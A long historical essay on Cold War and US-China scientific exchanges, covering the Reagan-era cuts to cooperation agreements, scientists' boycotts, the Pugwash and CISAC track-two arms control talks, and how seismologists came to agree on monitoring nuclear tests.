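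From then on, American agencies had to submit every planned event to the State Department. Thomas Pickering, the assistant secretary of state for science, explained the results to the U.S. House of Representatives. A Soviet delegation on science policy could not come because a deputy minister was to lead it. An American trip to discuss coal mining did not go ahead because the United States had too little to gain. The government made exceptions for humanitarian subjects, so Soviet experts on fire-resistant buildings could still visit and six American cancer researchers could still go to the Soviet Union.

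The administration cut activities but kept the agreements. Pickering said that building the framework had taken a long time and that rebuilding it might take years. He also wanted to keep enough work going for American researchers to continue their projects and for the working-group chairmen to stay in their posts.

Reagan went further after Poland declared martial law. In 1982 he let three agreements lapse: space in May, energy in June, and science and technology in July. The agreements on health, artificial hearts and the environment seem to have come due in the same months, but his administration extended all three to 1987, so it was choosing by subject as well as by expiry date. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, it also broke off talks on renewing the transport agreement.

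State Department figures in the Reagan Library file show how unevenly the cuts fell.

| Agreement | American participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 | Status in early 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% | Renewed |
| Health and artificial hearts | 54% | In force |
| Transport | 50% | Suspended |
| Environment | 45% | In force |
| Agriculture | 21% | In force but inactive |
| Science and technology | 11% | Lapsed |
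| World oceans | 5% | In force |
| Energy | 0% | Lapsed |

Participant numbers can understate an agreement's value. Participation under the oceans agreement had almost disappeared, but in 1982 a single Antarctic cruise, with 13 Americans aboard a Soviet ship, saved the US ocean agency about $1.25 million. Useful agreements did not always survive. Reagan let the space agreement lapse even though the same file describes space as one of the few fields in which the United States had clearly gained more than the Soviet Union.

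Health research had several advantages. Few people would object to curing heart disease, and the work carried little military risk. Some of it had run for so long that stopping would have wasted years of data. One study followed 1,648 patients with advanced heart disease, about a third of them Soviet. American surgeons operated on one group, while Soviet doctors treated a similar group with an intensive course of drugs. Each country also gave a reference group conventional treatment. If the two reference groups fared alike, the researchers could fairly compare surgery with drugs. The design required patients in both countries, diagnosed by the same rules.

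The agreements remained in force but weakened under the ban on high-level contacts. The United States could not appoint a new co-chairman for the environmental agreement, and even routine business became difficult. Projects were ending and nobody had authority to start new ones. The State Department wrote that it had kept the structure of five agreements "while watching them atrophy". By this stage several agreements had almost no activity left, although substantial work continued in health and atomic energy.

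The agencies involved wanted to resume cooperation, so Nixon's "vested interest" did exist among the people who ran the projects, but not among those who decided on sanctions. The Russian historian Yungblud (2022) similarly concludes in *The Way to the Rubicon* that the treaties shaped how the two powers competed but did not guarantee that their systems would grow closer.

### Scientists boycott the Soviet Union

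Some American scientists had begun to withdraw before their government did. In 1978 Soviet courts sentenced the physicist Yuri Orlov and the computer specialist Anatoly Shcharansky to long terms for human rights activity. In response, more than 2,400 American scientists, including 13 Nobel laureates and 113 members of the National Academy of Sciences, pledged to restrict their cooperation with the Soviet Union, according to JTA's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR*.

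On 22 January 1980, Soviet authorities arrested Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and by then the country's best-known dissident, and exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. The Federation of American Scientists raised the possibility of refusing to cooperate until he was released, the first time it had itself proposed such a boycott. The group supporting Orlov and Shcharansky added Sakharov's name to its own and organised a worldwide moratorium on cooperation, which went further than the American academy's suspension of joint workshops.

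The boycotters believed that Soviet leaders needed foreign science and would make concessions to regain it. Moscow radio and *Pravda* attacked the first pledge, while Sakharov and other dissidents praised it in a smuggled letter, according to APS's *Human Rights*. A State Department official told The Harvard Crimson that Soviet officials took protests by scientists more seriously than government sanctions, which they had expected. Press told Congress he hoped most scientists were not naive enough to think they could sway the Politburo on Afghanistan or Sakharov, but he credited their complaints with smaller changes, such as permission for more Jewish scientists to travel.

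All three men were free by the end of 1986, and the group disbanded as it had promised. The Hoover Institution's *Scientists For Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky records, 1975-2010* gives the group and the US government some of the credit. Their influence is hard to separate from the effect of Gorbachev's arrival in power. Orlov left in a swap that also involved an American journalist and an accused Soviet spy, and Gorbachev himself decided to let Sakharov return to Moscow. The boycott at least had a clear condition for ending, unlike the broader sanctions on scientific exchange.

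Refusing contact could also isolate Soviet scientists who had no part in the repression, including dissidents who depended on foreign visitors. But visits could put the exchanges at risk. In November 1983 Soviet authorities expelled the mathematical physicist Norman Zabusky, apparently to stop him from lecturing to scientists who had been waiting for permission to emigrate. Physics Today's *Soviets expel Zabusky before lecture to "refusenik" scientists* reported that no such expulsion had occurred in 25 years of academy exchanges.

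### The dispute over technology loss

Afghanistan and Poland explain when the cuts came, but the Defense Department had been worried since the mid-1970s about exporting know-how, the practical knowledge needed to design and make things. In 1976 a report for its Defense Science Board, usually called the Bucy report, recommended that export controls focus more on know-how and less on products. A country that learns to make an advanced machine, rather than just buying one, can keep producing and improving it. This put scientific exchanges under suspicion, because much of their purpose is to teach people how to do things.

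Outside government, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also argued that existing exchanges endangered national security, and it called for a full risk assessment before any new ones. In 1983 the White House ordered a review of efforts to stop the transfer of strategic technology to Communist countries, the first such review since 1978, according to the Reagan Library's *NSSD 1-83*.

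The National Academy of Sciences appointed a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. Its 1982 report includes a chapter on reforming the controls, *Improving the Current System*. The panel could not find adequate information on how much technology the country was losing. Federal agencies had not kept good records of how many visits they had refused or how often their controls had proved justified. The government also had no central assessment of which country was ahead in each field, so it could not properly weigh the risks and benefits of an exchange.

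The panel did accept that technology could leak from universities, and judged that the most effective route was through long working relationships and apprenticeships, in which a visitor picks up know-how by doing the work. This makes exchanges difficult to design, because the long laboratory visits that could produce real joint research also passed on the most know-how. The short meetings that filled the early years of the 1972 agreements were fairly safe but often unproductive.

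Corson's panel wanted narrower controls. The government's list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages and included techniques already in commercial use in several parts of the world. The list was secret, so many researchers could not consult it. The panel recommended cutting it to technologies that could significantly improve Soviet defences in the near term. It also proposed exempting unclassified information already available in the United States from export licensing, because there was no practical way to keep published work from reaching other countries.

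In a report to Congress on the exchange agreements covering 1981 and 1982, the State Department said that the intelligence agencies routinely checked proposed activities and rarely found a risk of losing militarily significant technology. When they did, the government cancelled or changed the activity. The report is reassuring about the projects that remained, but it is weaker evidence about the larger programme of the 1970s, because officials had by then removed many projects and kept mainly health, safety and environmental work.

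The United States also gained militarily useful knowledge from the exchanges, even on a subject as mundane as concrete. An American participant in a joint project on polymer concrete used what he learned to win a contract to build MX nuclear missile bases. State Department officials cited this as a reason to continue the project.

In September 1985 Reagan settled part of the dispute with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which covered federally funded "fundamental research" at universities, colleges and laboratories. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defined this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It did not include proprietary research or industrial design and production. According to the announcement published by the Reagan Library (1985), the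 products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government would mainly use classification, formally declaring the information secret.

Scientists had lobbied hard for the policy in NSDD-189. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed it but cautioned that much would depend on how officials applied it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum. The directive also did little to resolve the problem of long visits, because classifying a result does not stop visitors from picking up skills.

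## What did private meetings of scientists achieve?

American officials worried that visiting scientists would pick up know-how by working in a laboratory. At private meetings on arms control the participants mostly talked, so this risk was smaller. The best-documented result of these meetings is that American scientists persuaded at least one leading Soviet physicist that defences against nuclear missiles could be dangerous. Whether this changed Soviet policy is much less certain.

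### How a track-two dialogue works

The Pugwash conferences set the pattern for these meetings. A small committee decided whom to invite, often on a colleague's recommendation. According to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a conference usually lasted three to five days. Participants circulated papers in advance and agreed not to reveal afterwards who had said what in the discussions. The organisers set aside small rooms for unplanned talks and arranged concerts and picnics. Time magazine reported that Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet physicist, played Frisbee with an American scholar at one conference on the Black Sea.

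Everyone was supposed to speak only for themselves, but the Soviet authorities chose delegates they considered politically reliable, briefed them beforehand and debriefed them afterwards. Western scientists were freer to criticise their governments but had more trouble getting them to listen. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength": the state that controlled its scientists most tightly also gave them the most direct access to its leaders.

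The US government was wary of the meetings at first. In the early 1960s the State Department barred some of the government's arms control advisers from bilateral Pugwash meetings with Soviet scientists (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). But the US and British governments were also becoming interested, especially after a conference in Moscow in 1960. Jerome Wiesner, who had taken part in Pugwash, became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, and Henry Kissinger later took part in the meetings.

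### Claims about the test ban

The case for crediting Pugwash with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is fairly weak. Admirers often credit it with several treaties, of which this was the first. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* does the same, and presents today's meetings of Chinese and Western AI scientists as a similar effort.

At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of monitoring nuclear tests with sealed "black boxes" of seismic instruments. British Pugwash (2025) holds that the meeting and later discussions influenced the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. But the treaty allowed underground tests, the kind that seismic instruments detect best. In *Controlled Exchanges*, Wang (2019) reports that historians generally credit the treaty to Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who rethought the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis.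 Wang does think international scientific discussions clarified how to monitor a ban and eased what Kennedy called "vague fears" about its risks. Some of the most important of these discussions took place in official talks in Geneva rather than at Pugwash.

### Missile defence, 1964–1972

Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced limits on missile defence. American scientists argued that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, would make both countries less safe. If one country built a defence, the other could add enough warheads to overwhelm it, which would speed up the arms race. Defences would also give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis, because they might fail against a full attack but stop the weaker retaliation of a country that had already lost many of its missiles.

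Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, disagreed at first. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, he argued that the Soviet Union should have defences. Later that year he was more sympathetic to the American view. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between, according to Rani's case study of Pugwash and the ABM treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum. The conferences made such meetings possible, because in 1957 American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. From 1961 to 1975 some of them also met in a smaller group after Pugwash conferences. Millionshchikov and Paul Doty of Harvard chaired it jointly, according to von Hippel (2025).

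At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist supported limits on ABMs while a Soviet military official opposed them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet government officials attended a meeting of the smaller group.

Doty was a friend of Kissinger's and led a group of scientists who advised Kissinger informally while he was negotiating the ABM treaty. The 1972 treaty limited each country to two ABM sites, and from 1974 to one. Soviet officials had earlier wanted limits on offensive weapons alone. Physics Today credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government to accept limits on ABM systems.

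### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

*Unarmed forces* (Evangelista, 1999) makes the fullest argument that private meetings of scientists influenced Soviet policy on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), drawing on Russian archives and interviews. Soviet participants in Pugwash had personal and institutional links to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and to the officials in charge of arms control. The government followed their discussions, and one participant was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the top leadership. Soviet statements, public and private, also came to give the same strategic reasons for limiting ABMs that the Americans had given.

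*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) also describes a report that Millionshchikov wrote for the leadership of the Soviet Academy in September 1972. Millionshchikov claimed that several Pugwash proposals had later helped governments work out treaties, and he listed six agreements as examples, including the ABM treaty. The report is useful evidence of what Soviet scientists told their superiors, but Evangelista notes that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support for Pugwash, so he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. There is also very little direct evidence of scientists pressing the case on Soviet leaders.

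Sceptics doubt that Soviet delegates were free to change their minds. American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, and the charge was damaging enough that American participants refused money from Cyrus Eaton, the businessman who had paid for the first conference, because he was a friend of Khrushchev's. Kraft and Sachse accept that delegates constantly took up national positions, and describe Pugwash as "both a bridge and a battleground". Even so, the open disagreement of 1967 is hard to explain if Soviet delegates only recited official policy. State control can also help arguments reach a government, since one that debriefs its delegates will hear the arguments they bring home.

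A more serious objection is that Soviet leaders had their own reasons to accept limits. Brezhnev wanted an arms control agreement, and American officials were making the same argument against ABMs in the official talks. Soviet technical advisers may also have concluded that the defences would not work, in which case the Soviet Union would have lost little by giving them up. Rani thinks two possibilities are about equally likely. Either the advisers were all pessimistic and leaders would have agreed anyway, or some optimism remained and the scientists' warnings were crucial. Given those odds, Rani's description of the treaty as a "big win" for track-two diplomacy seems too strong.

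*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration also had mixed motives, pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. The treaty probably did little to slow the arms race directly, since the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly, but it improved relations and made later talks easier.

Scientists may also have influenced Soviet policy on "Star Wars", the missile defence programme that Reagan proposed in the 1980s. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists argued that cuts in offensive weapons would remove American political support for the programme. Gorbachev still demanded that Reagan keep the programme within the ABM treaty. After Andrei Sakharov returned from exile, he publicly argued that the programme would never have much military value and that Gorbachev should pursue cuts anyway. According to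 Physics Today, the Soviet leadership endorsed this view two weeks later. Two weeks is so short, however, that the leaders may already have been moving towards it.

### The academies' private channel

The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980 to hold private talks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Academy. According to the National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues*, no other channel existed at the time. The US academy also publicly protested Sakharov's exile that year. The meetings began in early 1982, just after the sanctions over Poland, and were still the committee's main activity in 1988.

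By then CISAC had 16 members, led by Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project. The members included a former chief of staff of the US Air Force and a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Private foundations paid for the work. The committee told US officials about its plans and discussions, but agreed with the Soviet side not to issue joint statements or public reports. Panofsky contrasted this with Pugwash, which also tried to influence public opinion. The secrecy encouraged frankness, but it makes the Soviet talks very hard to assess. When a Chinese scientist asked whether CISAC's advice influenced government decisions, Panofsky said the committee could not be certain.

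The Chinese talks are better documented, largely because Wang had access to Panofsky's diary and to Chinese memoirs. When Panofsky first proposed the talks, the Chinese Academy of Sciences replied that it was a civilian body and therefore the wrong partner. He had more success through his physics contacts. He was advising China on a particle collider, and T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, introduced him to Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons programme. In May 1988, with an undergraduate note-taker as the only other American present, Panofsky met about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts in Beijing, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb.

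A formal two-day meeting followed in October. Zhu had obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces, but did not attend the sessions. Panofsky gave him a brief report at the closing banquet and thought he was uninterested in the details. Years later, a Chinese participant said that the delegation had reported to Zhu every night and Zhu had suggested questions to ask and opinions to express.

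In 1991, Zhu became chairman of the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, a permanent counterpart to CISAC. Its later sponsor was nominally non-governmental, but the group's members all worked for the state. Their state employment does not seem to have hindered the talks, and it gave the Americans a direct route to the people who advised China's leaders.

### What came of the Chinese talks

In private meetings, each side learned where the other might change its position. China's official position in 1988 was that it would join arms control talks only after the superpowers had cut their arsenals deeply and stopped testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In private conversations that October, Chinese participants told the Americans that these conditions had softened considerably.

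Zhu's own views also changed. In 1963 he wrote a report calling the test ban "a big scam" intended to stop China from getting the bomb. At a meeting in Irvine, California, in 1991, he said people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. He also started training students in the physics of arms control, which gave China its own specialists in the field.

Knowing what the other side might do could also help weapons programmes. When the United States proposed a complete test ban in 1992, Zhu and his colleagues persuaded their government to speed up its nuclear tests. They had done the same in 1986, before the talks with CISAC began, so the Americans did not give them the idea. But Chinese weapons scientists probably wanted contact partly to learn what restrictions were coming.

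Influence on Chinese policy is no easier to prove than influence on Soviet policy. China had wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, but gave it up when it joined nuclear treaties in the 1990s. Panofsky believed that CISAC's arguments about costs and benefits had probably helped. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had resisted those arguments, changed his mind, but insisted it was because of the pollution such explosions would cause.

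The most concrete result is the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which the two groups published in 2008 after 20 years of discussions. It contains about 1,000 terms, and neither side could easily have produced it alone. The leader of the Chinese team came from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The National Academies say the work led to an official glossary that China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France presented at a 2015 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

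Political crises interrupted the talks at least once. After Chinese troops crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the US academy suspended its exchanges with China, and CISAC did not meet the Chinese group again until October 1991. In 1999, the Cox Report, the product of a congressional inquiry, accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. Cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended, but the scientists' talks eventually continued.

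A later dialogue that depended on Pentagon money fared worse. It began in 2004 as a "track 1.5" dialogue, which differs from track two in that government officials also take part (Santoro, 2022, *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*). Officials and serving officers attended in a private capacity, according to Pacific Forum (2024), the think tank that ran most of the meetings. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the dialogue over 15 years. The dialogue stopped in 2019 because Chinese participation was falling and American officials were frustrated that China would not agree to official talks, according to CGSR, a research centre at Livermore. The foundations that funded CISAC may have been more patient because they were not paying for a step towards formal negotiations.

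Unofficial contact continued the same year, when five Americans met 20 Chinese scholars and former officials in Shanghai (Pugwash, 2019). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) describes another round of unofficial US-China nuclear talks in July 2025.

### The limits of talk

Private meetings can create personal trust and a shared vocabulary, and they can help each side see early how the other's position is changing. They are much less useful for exchanging secrets. Rani found no evidence that either superpower used Pugwash to share its plans for missile defence, and doubts that trust between scientists made officials more trusting.

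Good access to leaders does not guarantee better relations either. At one set of unofficial talks in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said it was too late to avoid a US-China arms race, and other Chinese experts were only a little less pessimistic. Senior Chinese officials received a summary of their opinions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks these opinions very probably contributed to China's decision to suspend official talks.

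The Soviet experience may also be a poor guide to what Chinese scientists can achieve. Evangelista points out that American and Chinese experts are in contact far more often than American and Soviet experts were, so a meeting of arms control scientists is less special. He asks whether Chinese leaders would follow scientists' advice if the rest of the security establishment opposed it.

Meetings are weakest at settling technical disputes in which governments have a stake. In 1959 Panofsky led the American side in official talks on detecting nuclear tests in space. Whenever the delegations disagreed, the Soviets thought detection was easier than the Americans did, and each side's view suited its government's political position. Panofsky concluded that the attempt to separate science from politics had essentially failed. Joint measurements might have done more to settle such disagreements than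 further discussion.

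## How did the two sides agree on a way to measure nuclear tests?

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record the waves. To check whether another country is obeying a test ban, a government has to work out whether an explosion or an earthquake caused the waves. If a treaty limits the size of tests instead of banning them, the government also has to estimate the yield, which is the energy the explosion released. Scientists measure yield in kilotons, each about the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.

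American and Soviet scientists argued about these problems for 30 years. For most of that time, each side knew the exact yields of only its own explosions and had little reason to trust the other's figures. The dispute over yields eased only after 1988, when each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site.

### The experts' agreement of 1958

In the 1950s the main way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground should first move down at some of the stations. This first movement is small, and background noise can easily hide it, so the method needs several stations with a clear signal.

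President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a test ban. Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he agreed to the plan in May 1958. Scientists from eight countries, four in each bloc, met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Barth notes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the scientists had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

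The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. An American plan for one-kiloton explosions needed about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British compromise designed to identify five-kiloton explosions, with 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. The experts expected this system to identify 90 percent of events of that size or larger. Between 20 and 100 events a year would remain in doubt and require on-site inspection.

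The Soviet delegates conceded more than many Americans had expected. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's internal CIA account, lists their main concessions: 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory, foreign observers on flights to collect radioactive debris, and the principle of inspection. Many in the American delegation had suspected that Moscow wanted to test in secret while a ban kept the West from testing. Scoville came to doubt this because the Soviets had pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton explosions.

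The conference left open who would decide when to inspect. Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection. The Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member country.

### How new data upset the agreement

In October 1958 the United States fired several more underground tests in Nevada as part of the Hardtack II series. The signals were only about 60 percent as strong as seismologists had expected based on Rainier. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that American officials learned on 30 December that a group of seismologists had concluded the experts' statements about five-kiloton explosions "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". The officials decided to tell the Soviet delegation before the press, because announcing the finding publicly first would cast doubt on American motives.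 The Soviets still refused for months to consider the data.

When Soviet, American and British scientists discussed the new tests in November and December 1959, they drew opposite conclusions from the same recordings. One dispute was over the magnitude of Blanca, an explosion in Nevada. The Soviet seismologists calculated 5.1 after leaving out two Californian stations with unusually low readings and the stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans kept every reading and calculated 4.8.

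This difference mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. If a one-kiloton explosion gives a weak signal, monitors have to pick it out from many more earthquakes. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as such an explosion, while the Soviets estimated 3,000.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but the meeting records contain no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans had no instructions to stress disagreement. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who supported a test ban, even presented a theory that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, although this theory damaged the ban's prospects. Deliberate distortion therefore does not fully explain the split. The data were thin enough for honest scientists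 to disagree, and each delegation seems to have resolved the doubts in the direction it already favoured.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the American estimates turned out to be far too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to tell from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. An American panel had warned in 1959, in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, that the estimates were limited by a "small sample of nuclear test conditions".

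Another Soviet claim from these years also seems to have been right, but the Americans could not check it. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan. Soviet officials reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion under the conditions of the Rainier test. The American physicist Albert Latter would not accept this because the Soviets had given no confirming details. Richards and Zavales would now expect both explosions to have a magnitude of around 4.5. The claim was useful because it suggested that waves travelled better from Soviet Central Asia than from Nevada, but without a measurement made by both sides, Latter could not tell it from propaganda.

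The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued them. But the dispute transformed seismology. In the early 1960s, the Defense Department raised government funding for the field more than thirtyfold. Richards and Zavales write that by the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as the United States had demanded in 1963, although nobody had built the network that the experts designed.

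### Twenty years of designing a network

The Group of Scientific Experts took up the unfinished design work in 1976. Sweden had proposed the group as a way to make some progress while governments disagreed about a complete test ban, according to VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017). Its members, mostly seismologists, could design a network but had no authority to negotiate a treaty. They reported by consensus, so American and Soviet experts both had to accept their reports.

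The narrow task helped the Group keep meeting when relations were bad, but the work slowed. The Group issued its second full report in July 1979 and its third only in August 1984. It also had unusual continuity, with the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal serving as scientific secretary for all 20 years, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic research centre where he worked. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996) records that the Group had reached its 45th formal session by August 1996, with Ola Dahlman of Sweden in the chair.

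The Group tested its designs in three worldwide trials. The first, in 1984, concentrated on basic measurements such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. Full recordings are more useful, because analysts in another country can check the measurements for themselves. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings as well, and the next year the Group agreed to a second trial that would include them.

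That trial ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991. According to a Conference on Disarmament report, 34 countries took part and supplied data from 60 stations for 42 consecutive days. Each country sent its data to experimental international centres, which processed them and sent every government a list of events. The trial therefore tested every step from recording the data to reporting the events.

The third trial began at full scale on 1 January 1995. It used a single international centre, and the design called for about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones. According to Ringdal (1996), the system had to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system, and its first year showed that the concept worked. Ringdal was judging his own project, as the Group's secretary, but governments accepted much the same design for the treaty. The trials are weaker evidence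 about cooperation between enemies, because only the first took place during a tense period and the Soviet Union no longer existed by the third.

The mandate for negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, required governments to take account of the Group's work, according to the Acronym Institute. The treaty's monitoring system includes the seismic network. The system's designers used that network as the model for the others, which detect sound waves in air and water and radioactive particles. The treaty's technical secretariat started work in March 1997 with nine people. It later had 300 monitoring facilities around the world, according to the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the system.

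The network's stations still collect data, even though political support for the treaty has weakened. The United States and China signed the treaty in 1996 but have not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, according to the CTBTO's *Frequently asked questions*.

VERTIC summarises several lessons that Dahlman drew from the Group. Scientists could prepare a verification system before any government had agreed to negotiate. Governments were willing to pay for stations and trials, and not just to send experts to meetings, because the Group was formally linked to the disarmament conference. A long mandate kept the work consistent. VERTIC was promoting a similar group for nuclear disarmament when it wrote this, so it had a reason to present the precedent favourably. The Group did little to settle the main American-Soviet dispute of the 1980s, over the size of Soviet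 tests.

### Why the same magnitude meant different yields

In July 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The choice of 150 probably had little to do with measurement. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could easily have monitored any of these limits.

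Detecting such a large explosion was simple, but estimating its yield was harder. Seismologists use a formula of this form:

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the magnitude of the seismic waves and Y is the yield in kilotons. Scientists work out the constants a and b from explosions whose yields they know. To estimate an unknown yield, they solve the formula for Y, which gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

The constants differ from place to place. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives one pair for the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and another for Nevada. The table applies both pairs to a magnitude 6.1 explosion.

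| Test site | a | b | (6.1 − a)/b | Implied yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 2.20 | about 158 kilotons |
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 2.69 | about 490 kilotons |

A yield of 158 kilotons is slightly above the treaty limit but well within measurement error, while 490 kilotons would be a flagrant violation. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for a Soviet explosion would therefore conclude that the Soviets had cheated when they probably had not.

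The cause is the rock beneath the test sites. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The mantle under Semipalatinsk absorbs much less, so an explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal at distant stations. American scientists had evidence of such differences by the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

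Both countries began observing the threshold in 1976, before either had ratified the treaty. US Air Force analysts soon reported Soviet tests far above the limit, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for the difference between the sites. But it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests.

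The published formulas show how large the remaining error could be. A legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 6.08, which the Nevada formula converts to about 470 kilotons. If an analyst corrects for half the difference between the sites, the estimate is still about 265 kilotons. The government's constants were secret, so these figures only illustrate the error and are not the government's estimates.

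From 1981 until 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the limit. Van der Vink and Paine blame the inadequate correction for these accusations. Even with the best correction, they write, a few Soviet tests appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but all of them fall within the scatter expected if the true yields were 150 or less. The accusation therefore has very little support, although this does not prove that every Soviet test was legal.

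Random error confused the debate further. In the 1970s American officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that if a country repeatedly tested at 150 kilotons, 95 percent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that the chance of a 300-kiloton explosion registering as 150 or less is below one in 40. A government planning to cheat could not count on a low reading, since the same test was equally likely to register as more than 600 kilotons.

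Seismologists could also have reduced the random error by combining estimates from different kinds of wave. If three independent methods are each accurate to a factor of two, their combined estimate is accurate to a factor of about 1.5 (2 to the power 1/√3). Two of the other kinds of wave were often too weak to record far from the explosion, so this approach worked best with stations inside the Soviet Union.

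To remove the error caused by the rock, American scientists needed to know the true yields of some Soviet explosions, because more readings alone would not help. The treaty's original protocol provided for an exchange of yields for two tests in each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. Several senators did not want to ratify until they had more confidence in the measurements, so the lack of yield data became a reason not to ratify, even though ratification would have supplied the data.

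### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), set up the first American seismic stations near the main Soviet test site. On 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project's purpose was to show that "verification is not an obstacle" to a test ban. NRDC also hoped to improve estimates of yields under the 150-kiloton limit.

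The project was private on the American side, but the Soviet government backed it. The Soviet leadership endorsed the agreement on 9 July 1986 (*On building seismic stations*, 1986), after receiving a memo signed by the foreign and defence ministers, among others. The leadership instructed the academy to assemble a team and the Foreign Ministry to inform the Americans of the government's support. That same day, a team from three American universities set up the first station, according to Berger, Brune and colleagues in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The American researchers worked beside their instruments in Kazakhstan, whereas Pugwash scientists had discussed using sealed seismic boxes in 1962.

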